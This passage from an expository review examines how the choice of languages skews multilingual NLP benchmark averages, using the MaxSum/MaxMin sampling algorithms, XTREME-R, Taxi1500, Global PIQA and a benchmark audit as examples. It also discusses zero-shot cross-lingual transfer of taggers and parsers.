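| Q | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

MaxSum picks P, which has the larger total, even though P is very similar to Y. MaxMin picks Q because it is not close to either. MaxSum therefore suits a variety sample, which aims to include unusual languages, and MaxMin suits a probability sample, in which the languages should be independent.

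Neither algorithm is guaranteed to find the best possible set. There is no known fast way to do that, and when Ploeger and colleagues tried to check every combination, the program did not finish. Choosing one language at a time is a shortcut, but anyone who uses the same data gets the same sample, except when languages tie.

### Results for 20 languages

They compared the algorithms with four simpler methods. The convenience sample consisted of the 20 languages that the audited papers used most. The others were random choices from all of Grambank, from different families and from different genera. Overlap in this table is the average share of features on which two languages have the same value, so a lower figure means more diversity:

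| Method | Mean pairwise distance | Overlap | Inclusion | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convenience | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Random by family | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Random by genus | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| MaxMin | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| MaxSum | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.86 |

Sampling by family was hardly better than picking languages at random, and the differences were within the variation between repeated runs. This is probably the best evidence against using family as a stand-in for grammar. The convenience sample was slightly less diverse than the others on three of the four measures.

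MaxSum and MaxMin did clearly better than the other methods, partly because they choose languages by distance. Their high average distance therefore shows only that they work as intended. Entropy is not independent evidence either, because an even split between "yes" and "no" maximizes both entropy and the number of language pairs that differ.

A sample can be more diverse without being more representative. If 10% of the world's languages have some feature, a sample that reflects this has an entropy of 0.47 for that feature. The entropy would reach 1 only if half the sample had it. The random samples averaged 0.68, so MaxSum, at 0.86, greatly over-represents rare values. This is useful for finding where a model fails, but less useful for estimating how well it does on a typical language. In Ploeger and colleagues' experiments, test scores from MaxMin samples were generally closer to the average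 over all available languages, while convenience samples gave much higher scores.

### Missing values

Grambank has gaps, so the algorithms need a way to compare languages with incomplete entries. Ploeger and colleagues use only the features recorded for both languages and scale up the result:

dist = √(*m* × *d* / *s*),

where *d* is the total number of features, *s* is the number recorded for both languages, and *m* is the number on which they differ. If two languages have 160 of 200 features in common and differ on 40, the distance is √(40 × 200 / 160), or about 7.1. The program then rescales all the distances to run from 0 to 1.

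This method assumes that the languages differ on the missing features as often as on the recorded ones. If two languages each lack a different quarter of their values, only half of the features are recorded for both, so the distance between them could be quite inaccurate. Both algorithms look for large distances, so they may tend to pick languages whose distances are overestimated.

Removing languages with large gaps reduces this problem but brings back bibliographic bias, because poorly described languages can then never be chosen. Automatic coding may help. *LLM Agents as Computational Typologists* (2026) presents a system that uses a language model to infer Grambank values from published grammars, with Japhug, a Sino-Tibetan language of China, as one example. The system cannot code languages that have no published grammar.

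### Languages without datasets

The algorithms can select a language for which there is no test data. Ploeger and colleagues used MaxSum to find the language that would add the most diversity to each of five existing datasets. For three of them, including Universal Dependencies, it was Tariana, an Arawakan language from a remote part of northwestern Brazil. Adding it to XCOPA, which has 11 languages, would raise entropy from 0.60 to 0.67. In Universal Dependencies, which already had 158, entropy would rise only from 0.681 to 0.687.

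They recommend first narrowing the list to languages whose speakers want the technology and can help build it, rather than having everyone collect Tariana data. For Universal Dependencies, they tried a list of languages that people had already offered to annotate. Of the 17 that were in Grambank and not yet in the collection, MaxSum selected Seri, a language isolate spoken in Mexico. Adding it would raise entropy from 0.681 to 0.685, about two-thirds of the gain from Tariana.

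Most researchers have to use existing data, which restricts their choice of languages much more. Tatariya, Poelman and de Lhoneux (2025), in *On the Interplay between Positional Encodings, Morphological Complexity, and Word Order Flexibility*, used this sampling framework to find languages with different word-order features. They needed languages with plenty of pretraining text and with test data for their tasks, and ended up with Basque, English, Hebrew, Hungarian, Italian, Tamil and Turkish. These come from six families, counting Basque as one, and vary a good deal in how freely they order their words. But none has verb-first as its dominant order, and none is native to sub-Saharan Africa, East Asia, the Americas or the Pacific.

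## Multilingual benchmarks and the averages they report

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with an agreed way of scoring the answers. A multilingual benchmark sets the same task in several languages, and papers usually report the average score over those languages. This average depends on the choice of languages as well as on the model. If most of the languages belong to a group that the model handles well, the average will be higher than the model's typical score across the world's languages.

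### Three ways to average the same scores

Suppose a test has ten languages. A model scores 80 in each of the nine suffixing languages and 40 in the only prefixing one. Suppose also that 30% of the world's languages are prefixing. The same scores then give three averages:

| Weighting | Calculation | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Each language in the test counts equally | 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 | 76 |
| Each group counts by its share of the world's languages | 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 | 68 |
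| Each group counts equally | 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 | 60 |

Most papers use the first method, which here gives a score 8 points higher than the second. With two groups, the overstatement is the better-scoring group's excess share of the test multiplied by the difference between the groups' scores: (0.9 − 0.7) × (80 − 40) = 8. It is zero if the test has the right mix of languages or if the model scores equally well on both groups.

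The third method shows whether a model performs well on every type of language, but it gives rare types as much weight as common ones. None of the methods can account for a group that is missing from the test, because that group has no score to weight.

### XTREME-R regrouped by prefixes and suffixes

Ploeger and colleagues tried the third method on XTREME-R, a popular benchmark from 2021 that combines ten datasets. It includes 50 languages, but individual tasks cover between 7 and 48. The researchers grouped the languages by whether WALS lists them as mainly suffixing or prefixing, averaged the scores within each group, and then averaged the group averages.

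The two tasks in the table are Tatoeba, the sentence-matching test from Artetxe and Schwenk's experiment, and tagging, which means labelling parts of speech in Universal Dependencies. The model is XLM-R, which Facebook released in 2019 after pretraining it on web text in about 100 languages.

| Group | Tatoeba: languages | Tatoeba: score | Tagging: languages | Tagging: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
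| Strongly suffixing | 28 | 82.1 | 28 | 79.8 |
| Weakly suffixing | 3 | 76.4 | 2 | 71.1 |
| Equally prefixing and suffixing | 1 | 58.6 | 1 | 74.3 |
| Weakly prefixing | 1 | 31.3 | 0 | – |
| Strongly prefixing | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| Few affixes | 3 | 77.4 | 5 | 46.0 |
| Not classified in WALS | 5 | 63.7 | 2 | 84.5 |
| **Average over languages** | 41 | 77.3 | 38 | 75.0 |
| **Average over groups** | | 64.9 | | 71.1 |

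Most languages in every task are strongly suffixing, and no task includes a strongly prefixing one. Ploeger and colleagues recalculated 25 averages, for up to three models per task. Of these, 21 fell, and the median change was a drop of about two points. On MLQA, a question-answering test in seven languages, XLM-R's average rose from 72.7 to 73.3.

The paper says its group averages exclude unclassified languages, but the published figures can be reproduced only by counting those languages as a separate group. Without them, the averages are 65.2 for Tatoeba and 67.8 for tagging.

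Equal weighting also exaggerates the effect, because strongly suffixing languages really are common. In WALS they make up 406 of the 969 languages classified for this feature (42%), while 94 are weakly prefixing and 58 strongly prefixing. Weighting each group in the table by its share in WALS gives about 72 on both tasks. By that estimate, the usual average overstates XLM-R's score by about six points on Tatoeba and three on tagging. The estimate leaves out the strongly prefixing languages, in which nobody tested the model.

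### Is the difference due to grammar?

Many of the groups contain a single language, so a regrouped average can depend heavily on one score. The rise on MLQA came from one language with few affixes, which made up half of the new average. In Mewsli-X, a search task, one weakly suffixing language pulled XLM-R's average down from 45.8 to 36.2.

The weakly prefixing language is Swahili. XLM-R scored 31.3 on Swahili in Tatoeba, but it beat its own average there in finding names (69.9 against 64.4) and in answering questions from TyDiQA (66.4 against 64.3). A general difficulty with prefixes would presumably affect those tasks too, so it probably doesn't explain the low Tatoeba score. XLM-R's training data also contained far less Swahili than English or Russian, and one language is not enough to separate the effects of grammar from those of data volume.

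Regrouping by word order gave different results. XTREME-R has no languages whose dominant order is object-first or verb–object–subject. Verb-last and verb-first languages almost always scored lower than subject–verb–object languages, and XLM-R's average on Tatoeba fell to 72.8. But its tagging average rose from 75.0 to 77.5, largely because the four languages with no dominant order scored 87.0. The feature used to group the languages therefore affects both the size and the direction of the correction. These results show that an average can change a good deal with the mix of languages, but they are weak evidence that any particular feature makes a language hard.

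### How Taxi1500 was built

XTREME-R has too few languages to show how its average compares with one over a large part of the world's languages. Taxi1500, the topic test based on Bible verses, has far more. Ma, Imani and colleagues (2023), in *Taxi1500*, describe how they made it:

1. Three annotators agreed on six topics for verses from the New Testament: recommendation, faith, description, sin, grace and violence.
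2. They kept the verses for which at least two of them chose the same topic, and removed those that fitted several topics or none. This left 1,077.
3. Crowdworkers in the United States labelled the English verses, with ten labels for each, and the majority decided.
4. The researchers copied each label to the same verse in other translations. They kept languages with at least 900 of the verses, which gave 1,504 languages from 113 families.

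For example, the verse "He put James the brother of John to death by the sword" has the label "violence". In the zero-shot version of the test, a model learns from 860 labelled English verses and then classifies 111 verses in another language.

The labels are fairly subjective. The crowdworkers' agreement was 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so even an excellent model is unlikely to score close to 100.

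### Twenty familiar languages compared with 1,506

Ploeger and colleagues used Taxi1500 to compare ways of choosing 20 languages. Their convenience sample was again the 20 languages most common in papers that claim typological diversity. They compared it with samples from their MaxSum and MaxMin algorithms, with random samples from different genera, and with all 1,506 languages that they could match to Grambank:

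| Model | Convenience | MaxSum | MaxMin | Random by genus | All languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT (2018) | 39.7 | 12.7 | 13.7 | 13.5 | 13.7 |
| XLM-R Base (2019) | 56.8 | 7.7 | 13.8 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| XLM-R Large (2019) | 59.7 | 5.9 | 13.6 | 10.3 | 10.1 |
| Glot500 (2023) | 54.6 | 9.6 | 13.9 | 12.9 | 14.4 |

The average score over the convenience sample is three to six times the average over all languages. The two averages also rank the models differently. XLM-R Large scores highest in the convenience sample and lowest over all languages, so the convenience sample would have misled a researcher who wanted a model for rarer languages. Glot500, which was trained on about 500 languages, ranks third in the convenience sample but first over all languages.

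MaxMin came closer to the full average than MaxSum, which picks the most unusual languages and so gives something like a worst case. Averaged over ten draws, random samples from different genera were closer still, within 1.5 points for every model. But for three of the four models, single draws typically varied by about three points, so one random sample could easily be further off than MaxMin. MaxMin and random sampling are both far better than taking the 20 most popular languages.

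### Scores below chance

Ploeger and colleagues label these scores as accuracy, the percentage of verses classified correctly, but that cannot be right for the averages over all languages. Guessing at random among the six topics would get about 17% right, and always answering "recommendation", the most common topic, would get 26% right. It would be very strange for four models to average less than either, at 10% to 14% over 1,500 languages.

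Ma and colleagues report macro F1 for all their results, and the figures fit that measure. F1 combines two proportions for each topic: how many of the verses that the model assigned to the topic belong there, and how many of the topic's verses the model found. Macro F1 is the average over the six topics, so a model that never uses five of them scores zero on those five. If the test verses have the same mix of topics as the whole dataset, these simple strategies would score:

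| Strategy | Accuracy | Macro F1 (× 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer "recommendation" | 26% | 7 |
| Always answer "description" | 17% | 5 |
| Guess at random | 17% | 16 |

In Ma and colleagues' detailed results, XLM-R Large scores 5 in many languages, exactly what it would get by labelling every verse a description. The model probably works reasonably well in a small minority of languages and gives much the same answer to every verse in the rest, so its average of 10 does not mean that it has a little ability in most languages.

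### Familiar languages, rather than easy ones

The gap is mainly due to which languages the models were pretrained on. Ma and colleagues counted 73 languages that were in the pretraining data of all four models and 1,149 that were in none of the four. The popular languages in the convenience sample come mostly from the first group. They also include English, but the English score is not zero-shot because the models were trained on labelled English verses.

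Ma and colleagues also trained models on labelled verses in the target language. They did this for ten languages that all four models had seen in pretraining and ten that none had. These are the average scores for XLM-R Base:

| Training verses | Ten familiar languages | Ten unfamiliar languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 860 in English | 45 | 14 | 31 |
| 860 in the target language | 54 | 45 | 9 |

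With verses in the target language, most of the gap disappeared. The score for Hixkaryana, the Brazilian language with object–verb–subject order, rose from 6 to 49, just below German's 51. Its rare word order evidently did little to hinder sorting verses by topic, though topic classification may depend more on recognising words than on sentence structure.

Pretraining on a language was neither sufficient nor always necessary for zero-shot transfer. XLM-R Base scored 7 in Malayalam, which was in its pretraining data, and 38 in Magahi, which was not. Magahi is closely related to Hindi and uses the same script. Taxi1500 therefore shows that a convenience sample can mislead, but it provides little evidence on whether unusual grammar is the cause.

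### Translation and tokenisation

Ploeger and colleagues repeated the comparison for translation. They used Meta's NLLB to translate into English from 89 languages written in the Latin alphabet. The sentences came from FLORES-200, a test set that professional translators had put into about 200 languages. The scores are in BLEU:

| Languages | Average |
|---|---|
| Convenience sample | 46.6 |
| Random sample | 34.7 |
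| All 89 | 32.7 |
| MaxMin | 31.5 |
| MaxSum | 30.1 |

The convenience sample's average score is 14 points too high. Meta had trained NLLB on all of these languages, so the gap does not come from languages the model had never seen. However, the popular languages have much more training text, and many are European languages that share vocabulary with English.

The third test concerned tokenisers, which split text into pieces before a model processes it. Companies usually charge by the piece, so languages that a tokeniser splits into more pieces cost more and take longer to process. Ploeger and colleagues took 1,000 Bible verses in 571 languages and counted the pieces per verse for four tokenisers, including those of Llama 3.3 and Phi-4. For all four, the convenience sample gave a lower average than the full set, and generally a narrower range. The MaxMin sample was closer to the full set on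 both measures. A developer who estimated costs from the popular languages would therefore budget too little for most other languages.

### Do current models show the same effect?

The models that produced these task scores date from 2018 to 2023, and the newest tokeniser dates from late 2024. Leading models have since improved greatly, and on some tests the gap between languages has almost closed.

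*DeepSEA* (October 2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 99.2 in English and 96.4 in low-resource languages on mathematics, and 86.5 and 86.1 on science. With differences this small, changing the mix of languages would hardly affect the average. The gap was larger on questions about a passage of text, at 87.9 and 81.7. Smaller open-weight models did far worse in the low-resource languages, especially in translation.

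*Global PIQA* (2025) covers more languages. Over 350 researchers contributed questions about everyday knowledge, such as how objects behave. One part has 103 four-choice questions, translated from English into 131 language varieties. When the researchers later tested models from early 2026, the best closed models averaged more than 90%. In all but six of the varieties, at least one model reached 90%.

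The exceptions include four languages of southern and central Nigeria, all from the Atlantic-Congo family:

| Language | Best score of any model |
|---|---|
| Ekpeye | 33% |
| Idoma | 37% |
| Isoko | 60% |
| Urhobo | 66% |

Guessing would give 25%, and with about 100 questions the margin of error is roughly nine points, so the best result in Ekpeye is barely distinguishable from chance. These four languages have little effect on an average over 131 varieties. Raising the best score in each to 95% would raise the average of the best scores by only 1.4 points.

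Open-weight models still perform very differently across regions. Gemma 4 31B, the best open-weight model tested in *Global PIQA*, averaged 88.1% in European languages and 60.5% in sub-Saharan African languages. Its average across all the varieties was 82.4%, which is a poor guide to its performance in either region.

### Writing in a low-resource language

Answering a multiple-choice question requires a model to understand a language but not to write it. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) tested both skills. A model translated 200 English texts through a chain of four languages, such as Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani, and then back into English. Another model compared the result with the original and deducted points for errors. Both texts were in English, so scoring them did not require proficiency in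 the four other languages.

The scores below are the percentages of texts that passed, with at least 80 points out of 100. There were three chains of high-resource languages and three at the medium level. The two low-resource chains each mixed well-resourced and poorly resourced languages:

| Model | High | Medium | Low | Average of eight chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0 | 94.7 | 59.2 | 86.7 |
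| Gemma 4 31B | 89.0 | 81.3 | 32.0 | 71.9 |
| GLM-5 (thinking) | 89.8 | 80.0 | 18.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 67.7 | 46.5 | 0.2 | 42.9 |

The averages again depend on the mix of resource levels. If half of the chains were low-resource instead of a quarter, and the scores at each level stayed the same, Gemini's average would fall from 86.7 to about 78 and GLM-5's from 68.4 to about 52.

A mistake in any language can make the whole chain fail, so the scores are probably lower than they would be for a single translation. The scores also don't identify which language caused a failure. Gemini passed 78.5% of the texts in the African chain, which included Swahili, Hausa and Amharic, but only 40% in the South American chain. Newer models may well do better, but as of April 2026 the effect was large even for the best model tested.

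These tests still leave out most languages. *ChiKhaPo* (Chang and Bafna, 2025) tests vocabulary in more than 2,700 languages, and six leading models did poorly on it. *Massively Multilingual Adaptation of Large Language Models Using Bilingual Translation Data* (2025) reports Taxi1500 results for models with about eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Most had trouble reaching 20% accuracy, even with three worked examples in the prompt. The paper's own best model reached 25.1%, slightly less than always answering "recommendation" would score. One version scored 62.1% on SIB-200, a topic test in about 200 languages, but only 24.9% on Taxi1500. Much of that difference probably comes from the additional languages in Taxi1500, though its verses and topics may also be harder.

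### An audit of 51 benchmarks

The October 2026 audit *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* shows which languages current benchmarks include. It breaks down 51 benchmarks into 242 datasets, counting a dataset used in several benchmarks only once. A language model extracted the details from papers, and the authors then checked them by hand.

The 219 languages belong to 29 families. Indo-European languages make up 38% of them, which is five times the family's share of the world's languages but lower than its share in Universal Dependencies. Atlantic-Congo has 39 languages (18%), almost exactly its proportional share, because of benchmarks made specifically for Africa. Tai-Kadai, which includes Thai, has three languages, which is also about its proportional share, although the audit describes the family as poorly represented.

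The clearest gap is in the Pacific. The audit found no language in the datasets from the Oceanic branch of Austronesian, which has roughly 500 languages, including Fijian, Samoan and Māori. The datasets also include very few languages from South America.

The number of datasets per language varies widely. Hindi, Chinese, Spanish, Swahili and Arabic each appear in 19 or more. The audit gives the share of languages that appear in only one as over a third, but also gives their number as 48, which would be 22%. Either way, the results for many languages can't be checked against a second dataset. The uneven counts also add a second skew to reported averages. If a company averages its results over many benchmarks, Hindi may count 19 times and a language with one dataset only once.

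The range of tasks differs even more. The audit uses Joshi and colleagues' six resource classes and sorts the tasks into 15 categories:

| Languages | Number | Categories tested |
|---|---|---|
| Class 5, the best resourced | 10 | 14 (median) |
| Classes 0 to 2, the least resourced | 160 | typically 1 to 3 |

For the least-resourced languages, most evaluation data covers translation, sentiment or simple classification. A good average on these tasks shows little about whether a model can follow instructions or write code in the language, because hardly anyone has tested those abilities.

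Safety has the least data. The audit counted each language in each dataset separately and found only about 25 entries that test safety or toxic language, nearly all in better-resourced languages. Of the 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 that it examined, four reported safety tests in several languages, and the rest tested safety only in English or reported no safety tests. A model may refuse dangerous requests less reliably in Zulu than in English, but readers could seldom tell from these reports.

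Eight of the 23 releases reported no multilingual benchmark. The other 15 mostly used the same few, and almost none used the benchmarks written directly in African and Indian languages. Companies therefore publish scores on less diverse data than is available.

### Translated test sets

Translation is the cheapest way to add languages to a benchmark. One set of English questions and answers can be translated into a hundred languages, and the scores are easier to compare because the questions are the same. The audit found that 56% of its entries, again counting each language in each dataset separately, were translated from English, 36% were written in the language itself, and 8% were partly adapted. The share of translated tests was highest in Europe and East Asia, and the share of original tests was highest in Sub-Saharan Africa.

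Some benchmark questions cannot be translated into every language. *Global PIQA* dropped one about the difference between melting and dissolving sugar because at least 25 of its language varieties use the same verb for both. The Ekpeye version lost two more questions because Ekpeye has no words for north, south, east and west. An Urhobo contributor explained that the language has only three colour terms, and used adapted English words for blue and yellow. Questions that can be translated into every language are therefore likely to be about distinctions that English also makes, and a benchmark made of them can cover many languages but miss much of how they differ.

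For this part of *Global PIQA*, a Gemini model wrote the first drafts and native speakers corrected them. The speakers changed about 25 characters per question on average, but 209 in Idoma and 274 in Ekpeye. The drafts thus needed the most correction in the languages with the lowest scores. Without these corrections, the low scores might have reflected bad questions as much as weak models.

Translated questions can also make a model look more capable than it is on local subjects. The second part of *Global PIQA* consists of questions that contributors wrote in their own languages, often about local food, customs or objects. In Lingala, a major language of the two Congos, the best score was 92% on the translated questions but 72% on the local ones. In Plateau Malagasy, the scores were 95% and 76%. The local questions have only two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%, which makes the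 drop more striking. However, the two sets may differ in difficulty, and contributors could write harder questions in one language than in another.

Some multilingual benchmarks barely test language ability. Skorobogat and colleagues compared six versions of open-weight models on MT-AIME24, a translated mathematics competition. The models' ranking was almost the same as on a similar competition in English (rank correlation 0.94), but it had no relation to users' ratings of the models in other languages (−0.09). The models did most of their reasoning in English, whatever the language of the question. A model that gets better at mathematics can therefore raise its multilingual average without improving in languages other than English.

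Round-trip translation matched the users' ratings much better, with a correlation of 0.94. But the comparison used only six versions of three models, and the ratings covered only seven languages, all well resourced. It is unknown whether the method predicts how speakers of Quechua or Hausa would rate a model.

Another weakness of translated tests is that a model may have seen the English originals during training. Earlier work cited in the audit found that this can raise scores on the translations too. To look for memorised questions, the audit compared each model's results on the original wording with its results on nine paraphrases. It found signs of memorisation in 68% of the combinations of model and language on PAWS-X, an older test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, but in only 1% on INCLUDE, a newer benchmark based on questions written in local languages.

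The method needs good paraphrases, which are harder to produce in low-resource languages. A low measured rate of memorisation in those languages may therefore mean only that the method failed to detect it.

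## Transfer of taggers and parsers to languages without labelled data

Many of the scores in XTREME-R and Taxi1500 come from zero-shot transfer from English. Developers have long used zero-shot transfer to get a part-of-speech tagger or parser for a language without labelled data. If the labelled data comes mostly from a few families, transfer might work well within those families and badly outside them. Experiments since 2019 partly support this, but being missing from the pretraining data often seems to matter more for a language than having no related languages with labelled data.

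### From English labels to a Turkish sentence

Zero-shot transfer of a tagger has three steps:

1. Pretrain a model on unlabelled text in many languages, typically by hiding some of the words and having the model predict them. The model comes to represent each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, which depends on the word's context.
2. Train a classifier on top of the model with labelled sentences in the source language. It learns which embeddings go with "noun", "verb" and so on.
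3. Run the tagger on the target language without further training.

The second step uses no target-language text, so the method works only if pretraining has already given the Turkish word for "chased" an embedding similar to those of English verbs. *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer* (2021) calls this surprising, because nothing in pretraining explicitly matches words across languages. In *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) hypothesize that pieces of text common to all languages, such as numbers and web addresses, draw the embeddings of the words around them together.

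Differences in grammar can still cause errors. "The dog chased the cat" is *Köpek kediyi kovaladı* in Turkish:

| Language | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | dog (subject) | chased (verb) | cat (object) |
| Turkish | *köpek*, "dog" (subject) | *kediyi*, "cat" (object) | *kovaladı*, "chased" (verb) |

In English, the subject usually comes just before the verb and the object after it. A parser that relied on this pattern would make *kediyi* (the cat) the subject of "chase" and would have no obvious role for *köpek*. Tagging is easier, but a tagger might label *kediyi* a verb because it is where the verb would be in English. The ending *-yi* shows that the cat is the object, but English nouns have no such ending, so the English labels do not train the classifier to use it.

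### Word order in multilingual BERT

Pires and colleagues trained mBERT taggers on Universal Dependencies and tested them on other languages in the collection, 41 in all. A tagger trained on Urdu correctly tagged 91.1% of words in Hindi, although the two languages share almost no written words because they use different scripts. The English tagger scored 87.1% in Bulgarian, which has the same basic word order as English, but 49.4% in Japanese, which puts the verb last.

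They then averaged the results by word order. The last column, calculated from their list of languages, gives the share of language pairs that belong to the same family:

| Source | Target | Accuracy | Related pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb–object | Subject–verb–object | 81.6% | 62% |
| Subject–verb–object | Verb-last | 66.5% | 32% |
| Verb-last | Subject–verb–object | 64.0% | 32% |
| Verb-last | Verb-last | 64.2% | 16% |

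Pires and colleagues conclude that transfer works best between languages with the same word order. This fits the results for SVO targets, but verb-last targets did slightly better with an SVO source than with a verb-last one. Relatedness may explain the difference, since most of the SVO languages are Indo-European, whereas the ten verb-last languages come from six families, counting isolates as families. Similarly, languages that put the adjective before the noun did slightly better with sources that put it after (75.1% against 73.3%).

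Other researchers changed the word order and kept the language the same. *Zero-shot Reading Comprehension by Cross-lingual Transfer Learning with Multi-lingual Language Representation Model* (2019) describes rearranging English training sentences into verb-last order before training mBERT to answer questions about a text. Results improved very slightly in Korean, which is verb-last, and worsened very slightly in English and Chinese. Deshpande, Talukdar and Narasimhan (2021), in *When is BERT Multilingual?*, altered the script, word order and syntax of four languages and measured transfer between each original and its altered version. The lack of shared word pieces hurt transfer significantly when the word order also differed. Transfer also correlated strongly with how well the embeddings of corresponding words matched (rank correlation 0.94 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another).

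Word order therefore seems to matter less by itself than in combination with other differences. But question answering depends less on sentence structure than parsing does, so the Korean result may understate how much word order affects parsers.

### Larger losses in parsing

Lauscher, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *From Zero to Hero*, trained taggers and parsers on English and tested them in 12 other languages. With mBERT, the English scores were 95.8% for tagging and 91.2% for parsing. These are the drops in nine of the other languages, in percentage points:

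| Target | Tagging | Parsing |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 9.6 | 14.3 |
| Russian | 16.0 | 28.1 |
| Italian | 19.8 | 17.1 |
| Finnish | 21.9 | 30.7 |
| Basque | 34.6 | 50.2 |
| Turkish | 35.9 | 46.0 |
| Arabic | 40.1 | 56.4 |
| Korean | 42.0 | 56.1 |
| Japanese | 46.1 | 60.1 |

(The table leaves out Chinese, and also Hindi and Hebrew, for which the paper prints identical drops on all three tasks it ran in both languages, probably a copying error.)

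The parsing score counts how many words the parser links to the right word, regardless of the label on the link. A parser that mistook the cat for the subject in the Turkish example would still get the same score, since both nouns depend on the verb either way. The drops would presumably be larger if the labels counted too.

Similarity to English in lang2vec's syntactic features correlated at 0.92 with mBERT's parsing scores and 0.90 with its tagging scores. The amount of pretraining text in the target language correlated less strongly, at 0.79 for parsing and 0.47 for tagging. These correlations don't establish that grammar matters more than data for these tasks, because languages similar to English also tend to have more text, and 12 targets are too few to separate the two effects. XLM-R's results are a further reason for caution. Similarity in sound systems predicted its tagging and parsing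 scores better than syntactic similarity did, although the model processes only text. Similarity in sound is probably a proxy for something else that these languages share with English.

Lauscher and colleagues also added a few labelled sentences in the target language. These are mBERT's averages over the targets:

| Labelled target sentences | Tagging | Parsing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.2% | 53.0% |
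| 10 | 80.2% | 66.7% |
| 100 | 87.1% | 74.8% |
| 1,000 | 92.6% | 82.7% |

The languages least like English gained the most. Lauscher and colleagues estimate that labelling 1,000 sentences costs about $73 for tagging and $280 for parsing, though finding annotators for a small language could cost far more. With 100 labelled target sentences, a tagger scored 87.1% whether or not it had first been trained on labelled English. For tagging, then, the choice of source language matters mainly when the target has hardly any labelled sentences. All 12 targets were in mBERT's pretraining data, so it is less clear how much ten labelled sentences would help a language that was not.

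### 65 sources and 105 targets

Lauscher and colleagues used only English as a source language. De Vries, Wieling and Nissim (2022), in *Make the Best of Cross-lingual Transfer*, trained XLM-R taggers on 65 languages from Universal Dependencies and tested each on 105. Accuracy averaged 94.1% when the source and target were the same language and 57.4% when they differed.

They then used a regression to estimate how much each property of a language pair adds to accuracy, holding the others constant:

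| Property | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Target language in pretraining | +19.2 |
| Source language in pretraining | +5.6 |
| Both in pretraining | +7.4 on top of these |
| Most similar basic vocabulary, compared with least similar | +12.7 |
| Same family | +6.8 |
| Same type of writing system, such as an alphabet | +3.6 |
| Same writing system | +1.4 |
| Same order of subject, verb and object | +1.3 |

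If the source is in the pretraining data, including the target as well adds about 27 points (19.2 + 7.4). A source that matches the target in family, vocabulary, script and word order adds about 26 points more than one that matches in none. So by this estimate, an almost identical relative helps about as much as pretraining on the target. Few low-resource languages have such a relative among the sources, and a distant one, with little similar vocabulary, would add only about seven points. Matching word order adds very little after controlling for family and vocabulary.

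The family effect is less open to confounding than the pretraining effect. De Vries and colleagues ran every tagger on every target and gave each target its own baseline in the regression. The family effect therefore mostly reflects differences between sources for the same target, and the target's absence from pretraining cannot explain it. The pretraining effect comes from comparing different targets, which also differ in other ways. Many of the targets missing from pretraining are ancient languages or have very small treebanks, which may account for some of the 19 points.

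The precision of the family effect is less clear. The paper reports a standard error as large as the effect itself, but calls the effect statistically significant. They cannot both be correct, so the standard error is probably a misprint.

### Which sources serve which targets

Very similar languages are often each other's best source. De Vries and colleagues found 11 such pairs, including Hindi and Urdu, Estonian and Finnish, Irish and Scottish Gaelic, and Croatian and Serbian. Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters and loanwords, were the only pair from different families.

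Romanian was the best source on average, at 67.2%, and English came 19th, at 62.4%. But 56 of the 105 targets are Indo-European, which favours Indo-European sources. De Vries and colleagues therefore also identified the best source for each of 30 groups of targets, treating branches of Indo-European as separate groups. For 23 of the 30 groups, the best source came from a different family.

Relatedness may still matter, because many groups had no related source, or only a poor one. The only Niger-Congo source was Wolof, which was not in XLM-R's pretraining data. Nine of the 12 sources missing from that data were among the worst quarter of sources. The other three (Faroese, Old East Slavic and Western Armenian) are each similar enough in writing to a language in the pretraining data that readers of one can understand the other. Marathi, Hebrew and Tamil were also poor sources, probably because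 each had fewer than 200 training sentences. A related source evidently helps little if the model represents it badly or has too few labels to learn from.

The choice of source language also matters for finding names. *MasakhaNER 2.0* (Adelani, Neubig and colleagues, 2022) reports that using the best source for each of 20 African languages, instead of English, raised F1 by an average of 14 points. This is a best case, because identifying the best source requires labelled data in the target language. Geographic distance and the number of shared names were the best predictors of transfer, probably because news from neighbouring countries often mentions the same people and places.

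Spelling conventions can also affect transfer. A model trained on English learns that a capital letter at the start of a word often signals a name. isiZulu, isiXhosa and chiShona put the capital after a prefix, as in their own names. A model could learn this convention from a source language that shares it, but not from English.

*MasakhaPOS* (2023) reports that choosing the right sources from Universal Dependencies also greatly improved tagging in 20 African languages.

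### Choosing a source in advance

Someone building a tagger for a language with no labelled data cannot test every source language to see which works best. LangRank, a 2019 program, ranks the candidates by typological distance, shared words, dataset size and similar properties. It does not account for how well a particular model represents each language.

Ebrahimi, Wiemerslage and von der Wense (2025), in *Model-Based Ranking of Source Languages for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer*, use the model's embeddings instead. For each word piece in some unlabelled target text, their program, NN-Rank, finds the five word pieces from the source languages with the most similar embeddings and gives a vote to the dataset each came from. The dataset with the most votes ranks first. For the French *probablement*, the five came from Italian, English, Slovenian, Catalan and Portuguese.

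They tested the rankings on tagging and on finding names. The table gives the average tagging accuracy of XLM-R with each program's top five sources:

| Candidate sources | LangRank | NN-Rank |
|---|---|---|
| At least 15,000 labelled sentences | 76.0% | 78.4% |
| At least 7,500 | 73.2% | 78.0% |
| At least 500 | 60.1% | 75.7% |

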